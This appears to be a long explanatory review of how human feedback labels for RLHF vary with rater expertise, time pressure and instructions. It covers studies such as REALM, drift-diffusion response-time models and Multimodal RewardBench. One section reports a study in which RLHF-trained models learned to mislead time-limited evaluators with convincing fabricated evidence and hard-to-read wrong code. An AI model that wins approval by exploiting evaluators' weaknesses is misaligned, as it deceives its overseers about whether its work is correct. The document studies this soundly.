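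A test with AI judges gives better evidence that the groups differed consistently. Three open-weight language models judged a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups were random samples from the same population, each judge should agree with both about equally often. Jha leaves the cause open but suggests one untested possibility, that the judges' training data came mostly from crowdworkers. The judges were also unreliable, reversing between 24% and 45% of their choices when the two responses swapped positions.

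### Why the rankings agreed

A model's position on a leaderboard depends on its win rate, so if experts replace crowdworkers and some winners change, changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if experts pick a different winner in 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons, turning 51 losses into wins and 41 wins into losses, the model's win rate rises by only one percentage point.

In MultiPref, switching groups changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Most neighbouring models were further apart than the switch was likely to move them, but one pair was only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculated a 38% chance that they would swap places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. For ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of at least one change was 86%, and for 20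 models it was above 99.9%. The identical rankings were therefore likely on this small leaderboard, but they don't show that rankings on larger ones would stay the same.

Agreement on individual items matters more for reward-model training, because a reward model learns from each comparison which features make a response win. Suppose that experts reverse the crowd's choices on medical questions because they prefer cautious answers, and reverse as many on coding questions because they prefer shorter programs. The reversals could cancel in every model's overall win rate, but a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would still learn to favour confident medical answers. Reversals unrelated to the responses' content would do much less harm, because such noise averages out over many labels. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement but tested only the AI judges.

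If Google uses its ratings only to compare whole systems, its position is closer to the leaderboard's. Non-expert ratings may be good enough when the systems differ clearly, but are less likely to be when Google is comparing two similar versions of Gemini.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee consistent labels either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the raters didn't know which model had written each one. After a 90-minute session to practise using the rubric, the psychiatrists independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

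The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and a common guideline classes anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their ratings differed from a response's average by about 0.60 points when the risk was support for suicidal ideation, compared with 0.46 for punishing behaviour related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

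The raters agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covered how clearly a response explained the AI's limitations. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Rater C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

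The interviews also revealed broader differences between the raters. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Rater B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again, while Rater C emphasised the user's cultural background. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. A 4 from Rater A and a 2 from Rater C average to 3, a score both had clear reasons not to give. The researchers doubt that more practice would have resolved the disagreement, and suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating.

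Raters who disagree on scores don't necessarily disagree as much in pairwise labels. If one rater gives every response two points more than another, both still prefer the same response in every pair. Rater C's scores for boundaries would tie about 85% of all possible pairs, so they would seldom contradict Rater A's choice. But a difference in strictness can't explain all the disagreement, because adding a constant to a rater's scores doesn't change a correlation, and the correlation between empathy and boundaries scores was 0.90 for Rater B and 0.40 for Rater A.

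The study is small, and each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so it can't show whether they would have given the same ratings again. They also explained their ratings afterwards, which may have made their choices sound more principled than they were. Still, Rater C's scores for boundaries closely fit the stated rule, so carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

### How REALM learns who is reliable

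If a dataset records which rater gave each label, a training method can try to work out whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this without any information about the raters' qualifications. Their method applies to questions with a fixed set of $K$ possible answers. It treats each label as a mixture of the language model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(y \mid x, i) = \eta_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\eta_i}{K}$$

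Here $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ on question $x$, and $\eta_i$ is the expertise of rater $i$, which ranges from 0 (the rater guesses at random) to 1. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

If a question has four options, the model gives option A a probability of 70%, and a rater with an expertise of 0.9 picks A, then the first term is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ and the guessing term is $0.1/4 = 0.025$. The first term is therefore 96% of the total. This share scales the label's effect on the model, whereas ordinary training gives every label a weight of 1.

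| Rater's expertise | Weight if the rater picks A | Weight if the rater picks D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The label also changes the estimate of the rater's expertise. The estimate rises when the model gives the rater's choice a probability above chance (25% here) and falls when the probability is below chance. Picking A therefore raises the estimate, and picking D lowers it.

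Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Flan-T5, a family of small language models from Google, using four datasets labeled by real people. From each dataset they kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the reference answers, which produced a wide range of rater quality in three of the four. REALM beat every alternative on those three, by an average of 2.9 percentage points over the best one. The largest gain was in identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, with one label per comment. On that task, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training and 96.3% for training on the correct answers. On the fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

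Majority voting sometimes did worse than using all the labels separately. On a dataset of toxic comments, it scored 66.6%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training and 73.1% for REALM, because the unreliable raters often outvoted the reliable ones.

The researchers also simulated raters on five question-answering benchmarks, and REALM had the higher average accuracy in 152 of 162 configurations. It usually ranked the raters correctly, but its expertise estimates were less accurate when questions had only two options. On one such benchmark, it estimated the expertise of a rater who was right 90% of the time at 0.28. Preference labels also have two options, and Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't test REALM on them. REALM gives each rater one expertise value per task, so it would assign a pharmacist the same expertise on drug doses and contract law if both appeared in the same task. It discards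 these values once training ends, unlike methods that give a reward model facts about the rater, such as age or country, as input.

### When a dissenting expert looks careless

REALM assumes that each question has one correct answer and that raters who disagree with it are guessing. Suppose a model assigns all its probability to the majority's answer on each of a set of four-option questions, and a pharmacist gives those answers 70% of the time. The pharmacist's best-fitting expertise is 0.6, because $0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7$. A bored rater who knows the majority's answer 60% of the time and guesses on the rest gets the same value. The pharmacist's estimate is the same whether the other 30% of answers are mistakes or corrections of the majority.

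REALM can favour a minority of raters over the majority, as it did in a simulation using PIQA, a benchmark of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. One simulated rater was right 90% of the time, and the other two were wrong 90% of the time. With the largest model, ordinary training scored 26%, far worse than guessing, while REALM scored 76%. The labels alone better fit the opposite conclusion, that the two were experts and the third was guessing, so REALM probably relied on Flan-T5's existing knowledge of everyday objects to identify the better rater. When the expertise values adapted slowly, a medium-sized model scored only 41%, because it learned the wrong answers before REALM could identify who gave them. On a specialist subject that the model knows little about, REALM could mistake several novices with the same misconception for experts.

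Related methods for preference data make a similar assumption. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct from the rater's reliability and the model's current prediction. If a rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks a response that the model gives a 5% chance of being better, the label has a 32% chance of being correct:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

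Training then aims for 32% instead of 100%, and the low figure also reduces the estimate of the rater's reliability. Cao and colleagues report gains on MultiPref and improvements of up to seven percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the responses. Its comparisons can't show whether the method kept the views of dissenting experts. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses several votes on each pair to estimate reliability, and reduces the weight of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. It explicitly assumes a "latent true preference" for each comparison. Applied to the psychiatrists' ratings, this weighting could give the least weight to some of the responses about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake would be most serious.

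Methods that allow for several sets of preferences may handle disagreement between raters better. *PrefMoE* (2026) divides reward learning among several sub-models. In tests on simulated robot movement, its performance barely changed as the number of raters grew from 10 to 100, while a method that filters out corrupted labels got noticeably worse. The filter gave limited protection against real differences in preference.

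Developers can also lose dissenting views before anyone records a label. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected its labelers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. Asking raters to judge some pairs again can help separate carelessness from a settled view, because a careless rater will often change their answer, while someone like Rater C should repeat it. But a novice who doesn't know about an error will also repeat their answer, so identifying missed errors still requires a reference answer or someone who can check the facts.

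## What does time pressure do to a judgement?

A pharmacist who would catch a wrong dose of lisinopril when given 15 minutes may miss it when given three, and the training label doesn't record that the judgement was hurried.

### Timers in rating work since 2025

Raters still faced short time limits after the rush to launch Bard in 2023. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that one rater's timer had shrunk from 30 minutes per task to 15, and WIRED reported timers of five minutes. Google had earlier defended its process by saying that it uses ratings in aggregate. Aggregation helps if hurried raters make unrelated mistakes, but not if a short limit leads most of them to make the same one.

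*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), reports a survey of 160 US data workers that ran from April to July 2025 (results announced in Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Some employers give each task an average estimated time, and more than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. The union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be over-represented. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters, whose work differs from judging chatbot answers.

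*digital boss* (Salomons, 2026), a personal account of AI training work, describes a tool that timed out and gave the task to someone else if a worker exceeded the expected time. The company also used working times to measure performance. Salomons calls time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, lists average handling time among the most widely used metrics in data work.

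These accounts show that many workers feel rushed. None of them compares judgements of the same answers with and without a timer, so we can't tell from them how much the workers' labels would change with more time.

### What timed evaluators missed after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often people with a time limit approved a model's wrong answers, before and after the model went through RLHF. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a small coding model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether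 each program was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the evaluators had to search the passage instead of reading it through. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

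For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. In the coding task, a program earned the reward by passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, without a reward model. These tests imitated the few simple ones that evaluators wrote in a pilot study.

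| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes when judging the models after RLHF. On the question task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. On the coding task, its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

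Every evaluator had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how many errors more time would have prevented. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and an average of 558 of the 600 seconds on the programs written after RLHF, so they may well have benefited from more. But approval of wrong answers still rose by 24.1 points when the reward model had learned from untimed judgements, about as much as when it was based on Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding answers that looked right. Time limits can help a wrong answer look right, but so can an evaluator's lack of knowledge or a persuasive style.

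The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages can't be generalized to current systems. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in a particular rating process. A three-minute limit is one such weakness, and developers who check the trained model under the same limit could miss the same errors as the raters.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain choices and response times together. A person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to commit to one of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, apply a simple version to preference learning. After a fixed period for taking in the question, the evidence at time $\tau$ is

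$$E(\tau) = v\tau + B(\tau)$$

Here $v$, the drift, is the difference in utility between the two options, and $B(\tau)$ is random noise whose variance grows in proportion to time. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches an upper boundary at $a$, and the second if it reaches a lower boundary at $-a$. A cautious person has boundaries that are far apart, and so takes longer but chooses more consistently. The model gives formulas for the probability of picking the first option and for the mean decision time:

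$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The function $\tanh$ is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values. The formula for $P$ is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of $2av$. A reward model that learns only from choices therefore estimates the strength of the preference multiplied by the rater's caution, and can't separate the two.

Suppose the drift is 2 and an unhurried rater has boundaries at plus and minus 1/2. The score difference is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 2$, and the rater picks the better option 88% of the time. Now suppose a deadline makes the rater settle for less evidence, which moves the boundaries to plus and minus 1/4. The rater's preference hasn't changed, but the rater now picks the better option only 73% of the time, and the score difference fitted by a reward model that ignores the deadline falls by half, to 1.

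If a deadline halved every score difference, the ranking of responses would stay the same. Reinforcement learning would behave as if the penalty for moving away from the starting model had doubled, which a developer could correct by halving the penalty. The ranking can change when a deadline affects some comparisons more than others. Suppose raters compare response A with response C in a hurried batch, where the drift is 2 and the boundaries are at 1/4, and compare B with C in an unhurried batch, where the drift is 1.5 and the boundaries are at 1/2. A then scores 1 point above C and B scores 1.5 points above C, so the reward model ranks B first even though the raters' preference for A over C is stronger.

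In this model, hurry makes choices noisier but never makes the worse option win more than half the time. The lisinopril example doesn't fit, because a rater who has time to look up the drug finds evidence that favours the other answer. The drift then changes direction partway through, which the simple version of the model doesn't allow. Something similar probably happened in Wen and colleagues' question task, where 58.5% of judgements were wrong after RLHF with one of the reward models. Guessing between two answers would have been wrong only half the time, so narrow boundaries can't explain this result. Misleading evidence can, and collecting more labels wouldn't average out that kind of error.

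### What response times add

Recorded response times can show how strong a preference is when the choices are almost unanimous. With boundaries at plus and minus 1, a rater with a drift of 2 picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and one with a drift of 4 picks it 99.97% of the time. A few dozen labels would hardly distinguish them, but the first rater takes 0.48 time units on average to decide and the second takes 0.25. In the college-aid example, the low-income students' choices are unanimous, but their response times might show how much the grant matters to them.

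If $c$ is 1 when the rater picks the first option and −1 when they pick the second, the formulas combine into a simple ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Li and colleagues use this ratio to estimate a person's preferences by linear regression. In simulations based on three datasets of real human choices, their method misidentified a person's favourite option less often than methods using choices alone, given the same total time for questions. The benefit came from questions where the person strongly preferred one option. Response times added little for close comparisons, where choices already vary enough to be informative.

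Each pair usually has only one or a few judgements, so a practical method has to predict the mean time for a pair from its content. Mistakes in that prediction can then distort the estimated preferences. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss that is less sensitive to them. Setting $a$ to 1, they first fit a rough estimate $\tilde r$ of the difference in reward, using choices alone, and an estimate $t$ of the mean response time. They then choose the final estimate $r$ to minimise the average of

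$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

where $Y$ is the choice, coded as 1 or −1, and $T$ is the recorded time. A simpler loss, $(Y - r\,t)^2$, has no correction term. If $r_0$ is the true difference in reward and $t_0$ the true mean time, the best value of $r$ under the simpler loss is $r_0 t_0/t$. An estimate of the mean time that is 10% too low therefore makes the reward difference 11% too large. Under the corrected loss, the best value is

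$$r = r_0 + \Big(\frac{t_0}{t}-1\Big)(r_0 - \tilde r)$$

The error is now the product of two errors. If the rough estimate is 20% too low and the time estimate is still 10% too low, the final error is only about 2%.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. They also tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, where it recovered the rewards more accurately than choices alone. However, they simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model as the true reward function. The test supports the statistical method but doesn't show that real raters' response times follow the drift-diffusion model. The method also assumes that everyone has the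 same reward function, apart from differences captured by the input features, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden context.

### ResponseRank with simulated and real times

ResponseRank, the method from Kaufmann and colleagues, compares raters only with themselves. It makes the weaker assumption that a rater's faster choices reflect stronger preferences, without assuming how much stronger.

Suppose a rater took 1.2 seconds on one comparison and 2.3 seconds on another. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the reward model's score differences for them, each measured as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Training adjusts the scores to make this probability as high as possible:

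$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The first factor increases with the gap for the faster choice, and the 1 in each denominator represents a fixed score of zero that both gaps should exceed. If $s_1$ is 1.7 and $s_2$ is 0.5, the probability is 42%. Swapping the two values lowers the probability to 17%, although the reward model would still predict both choices correctly. The method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when a group has only one comparison.

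In tests with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary reward model while using 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it on the real response times in MultiPref, and found that they weren't a useful signal of preference strength. They suggest this was because the raters also had to record the strength of each preference, judge qualities such as truthfulness separately, and write justifications. A recorded time of four minutes might therefore include one minute of deciding and three of typing.

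ResponseRank did improve accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points when it used agreement between raters instead of response times. Using the raters' stated preference strength gave a gain of 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The method can therefore benefit from a good measure of preference strength, but the response times in MultiPref weren't a good measure.

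### Adapting to an unseen rater

Response times may also help a model predict the choices of someone whose preferences differ from those in its training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) several labelled comparisons from a new person. The transformer then predicts that person's next choice without further training.

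Their theory covers a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. Let the vector $\phi$ describe how two responses differ, and let $z$ be 1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. The person's preferences are a vector $\theta$, so the probability of choosing the first response is $\sigma(\phi^\top\theta)$. The transformer averages $z\phi$ over the examples to get a summary $\mu$, then multiplies it by a matrix that training has fixed. To predict every new person correctly, this matrix would have to convert $\mu$ back into $\theta$ for all possible preferences. But the relationship between them is curved:

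$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\tanh(\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^\top\theta)\,\phi\big]$$

With a single feature that is always 1 or −1, a person with $\theta=1$ has a summary of 0.46 and a person with $\theta=4$ has a summary of 0.96. Multiplying the summary by 2.16 gives the correct $\theta$ for the first person but gives 2.09 instead of 4 for the second, so the model predicts an 89% chance of a choice whose true probability is 98%. More examples don't reduce this error, because the summary is already exact. Dividing the average choice by the average response time makes the relationship with $\theta$ linear, so a fixed matrix is enough.

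Sun and colleagues prove less than they claim when they call adaptation from binary labels "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures". In the one-feature example, a model that could apply the inverse of $\tanh$ would recover both people's preferences exactly from $\mu$. More generally, if someone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can learn their preferences from enough varied comparisons. The proof therefore establishes a limit only for this simplified transformer, and experiments are needed to test whether larger ones share it.

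The researchers tested the simplified transformer and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated raters. They also tested GPT-2 on a dataset of 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, which includes real response times. The food results below use 16 example choices from the new group of people.

| Model and data | Raters | Accuracy with labels only | Accuracy with labels and times |
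|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, simulated | Similar to training | 93.6% | 87.8% |
| Linear attention, simulated | Unfamiliar | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, simulated | Similar to training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2, simulated | Unfamiliar | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| GPT-2, food choices | Similar to training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-2, food choices | Unfamiliar | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped with unfamiliar raters in every test, though they reduced accuracy for familiar raters in the simulations. The food experiment is more convincing because its response times came from people. With only four example choices, the gain for unfamiliar people was smaller, from 58.1% to 60.5%. Choosing a snack is much quicker and simpler than judging two long answers about a drug, and the model received each participant's own ratings of the foods. MultiPref, where the results were poor, is closer to ordinary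 rating work.

### Fast because certain, or fast because hurried

All of these methods treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. The same formulas show how an unrecorded deadline can mislead them. This table extends the earlier illustration, with times in arbitrary units:

| Rater | Drift $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Picks the better option | Mean time | Estimate from choices, $2av$ | Estimate from choices and times, $v/a$ |
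|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 2 | 1/2 | 88% | 0.19 | 2 | 4 |
| Hurried | 2 | 1/4 | 73% | 0.058 | 1 | 8 |
| Unhurried, stronger preference | 8.65 | 1/2 | 99.98% | 0.058 | 8.65 | 17.3 |

The deadline halves the estimate from choices alone but doubles the estimate that uses response times. The second and third raters take the same average time, although the third's preference is more than four times as strong. A single fast answer could come from either.

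A boundary that stays the same does little harm. Li and colleagues note that dividing a person's utilities by the same $a$ leaves their ranking unchanged, and Sawarni and colleagues make the same argument for an unknown boundary. ResponseRank compares each rater only with themselves, which also allows for some people being more cautious than others. But if an employer cuts a rater's timer from 30 minutes to 15, the boundary may change partway through that rater's work. ResponseRank would then tend to treat the later judgements as stronger preferences. In Sun and colleagues' method, halving the boundary would double the weight of the hurried examples, which are less reliable. ResponseRank could avoid its error by grouping judgements by time limit as well as by rater, if someone had recorded the limit.

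A timer that passes unfinished tasks to someone else causes a different distortion. In the simple drift-diffusion model, the time a person takes on a given pair is independent of which option they pick, so discarding the slow answers doesn't change the win rate. It does lower the average recorded time, which makes the preference look stronger, and it removes more of the close comparisons, because those take longest. If everyone uses all the available time, as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' question task, response times contain almost no information about preferences.

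Repeated judgements of the same pair can separate hurry from certainty, because hurried raters disagree with themselves more often. Multiplying the two estimates in the table gives $2av \times v/a = 2v^2$, which cancels out the boundary $a$. The product is 8 for both the unhurried and the hurried rater, which recovers their drift of 2, while the third rater's product is about 150. This calculation needs enough judgements under the same time limit to estimate a win rate, and times that measure only the decision, but MultiPref provides neither.

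## How do instructions and question wording shape the answer?

Two raters with the same knowledge and plenty of time can still pick different answers if their employers ask them for different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of what they asked raters to do for their 2022 models. The accounts are too old to describe how either company collects feedback now, but they show how much a label's meaning depends on what the rater was asked.

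### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2022

OpenAI revised its instructions for InstructGPT's labelers as its researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. The rule for the final evaluations, unlike the one for training data, put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But according to an excerpt published by Ouyang and colleagues, an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still be rated higher, unless the task was in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical advice. OpenAI also screened candidate labelers for agreement with its researchers, looking for a rate of about 75% or more.

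Anthropic gave crowdworkers looser instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They selected workers for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. In a later check of about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", though at one stage roughly 20 people provided about 80% of the data.

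The crowdworkers had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests. A page of advanced instructions told them never to reward an invented flight price and to be suspicious of web links, because the model often made up websites. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with regular workers on Slack. Even so, workers often preferred responses with broken links.

Written instructions are an imperfect guide to which answers get the better labels. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked raters to favour humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. But on one test example, Anthropic's reward model strongly preferred a detailed, inaccurate account of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. Neither case is a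 controlled test of the instructions, and people wrote the election answers, whereas the training data contained model-written text.

### One click under four sets of instructions

Suppose a rater compares the two lisinopril answers and clicks on the short, confident one.

| Task | Instruction | What the click means |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Put helpfulness first | The confident answer serves the user better, even if the rater suspects it is less accurate |
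| InstructGPT, final evaluation | Put truthfulness and harmlessness first, especially for medical advice | The confident answer is at least as accurate and safe |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Pick the more helpful and honest response | The confident answer is better by the rater's own idea of help and honesty |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | Pick the more harmful response | The confident answer is worse |

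In red-teaming, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of its two responses. Anthropic had to reverse these choices to train for harmlessness, so the preferred response in that part of the data is the one the worker didn't pick. The conversation also continued from the response the worker picked, so red-teaming conversations tended to get more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

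Someone who knows the instruction can correct for a reversed click. Without the instruction, the four clicks look the same. Even reversing the right ones doesn't remove the conflict between criteria that made the merged reward model score more harmful answers higher.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

Which context a developer needs to keep depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

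- **Extension:** Raters answer as the system's designers would, on cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.
- **Evidence:** Raters supply information that the designers lack. This can be about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.
- **Authority:** Raters decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, like a small legislature. Their decision counts even if the designers think it is wrong.

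Coyne classes InstructGPT as "extension" because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic's project is closer to "evidence" because it relied on the crowdworkers' own understanding. Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, is an example of "authority". It lets a developer specify which groups of people should determine a classifier's prediction, and in what proportions.

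Coyne works out what each role implies for choosing raters, instructing them, checking their work and combining their votes. A developer may be able to use the same reasoning to decide which context to treat as noise.

| Role | Context to discard | Context to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Raters' identities, personal views and disagreements | The exact instructions, and some labels by the designers to check against |
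| Evidence about a fact | Raters' tastes | What each rater knew, and whether they had the time and means to check |
| Evidence about a community's views | Raters' technical expertise | Every vote, and how well the raters represent the community |
| Authority | Raters' expertise, and whether the designers agreed with them | Every vote, how the developer chose the raters, and the question they decided |

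A developer contradicts itself if it removes raters for disagreeing with its staff and then presents the remaining votes as the public's decision. Coyne warns that such a claim can appear to shift responsibility for harm to the raters while the developer keeps control.

Raters may also be unsure whether their role is to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. OpenAI instructed its labelers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by any of these. Coyne suggests that this kind of ambiguity partly explains why raters often disagree. However, all 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. The survey was small and voluntary, and labelers could each have felt sure of the task while understanding it differently.

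Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities and giving each a suitable role. People who can check a dose should judge its accuracy, while a company can reasonably decide its assistant's tone for itself. An overall preference between the lisinopril answers combines accuracy and tone, so no single role suits it.

### The case for discarding rater context

The best argument for discarding information about raters comes from the extension role, in which raters apply the designers' standard. A company is responsible for how its assistant behaves, so it needs to set one standard and apply it consistently. A rater who departs from that standard has made a mistake, however sincere, and a model that learned each rater's habits would learn the mistakes too. Combining votes removes many of these mistakes. If each rater independently matches the designers' choice 75% of the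 time, a majority of three matches it 84% of the time, and a majority of nine matches it 95% of the time.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. Individual differences seem to have mattered little, although OpenAI had screened the labelers for agreement, which would have made them more alike.

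This argument justifies discarding raters' identities in a project with a single standard, but not the instructions that communicate that standard to the raters. The labelers in the five groups all worked for the same project, so the experiment can't show how well a reward model would predict choices made under different instructions. A majority vote doesn't correct a shared misreading either. If an ambiguous sentence leaves each rater with a 40% chance of matching the designers, the majority vote of nine raters matches them only 27% of the time.

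### Clearer instructions in Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) reports how much agreement can change when researchers rewrite their instructions. The benchmark, from Meta, tests how well AI judges assess responses to questions about images. For its general questions, three annotators judged whether each of two responses was correct and which was better.

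In pilot tests, some annotators marked responses wrong over details that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and defined these for vision, reasoning and knowledge. Unanimous agreement on correctness among three annotators rose from 61% to 75%. Agreement between pairs of annotators therefore rose from 74% to 83%, since one of the three pairs still agrees when three people split on a yes-or-no question. For comparisons between responses, the rate of non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

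The researchers changed the instructions over several pilots and don't describe a control group, so practice or a different mix of examples may explain part of the improvement. The new instructions also changed what "correct" meant. Annotators now had to reject a caption that only identified a picture as "a photo of a person" because it left too much out, even though it contained nothing false. Combining labels from before and after the revision would mix two definitions of correctness. The increase in agreement is a gain for a benchmark with one intended standard, but in a study of how much the public's views vary, removing disagreement this way could hide that variation.

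### Bias from the examples in instructions

Instructions can also influence raters in unintended ways. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed the same short word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name".

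Some of these patterns might be natural ways to ask about the subject. To check, Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the benchmarks without showing workers any examples, and the main pattern became much less common. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after result from Multimodal RewardBench.

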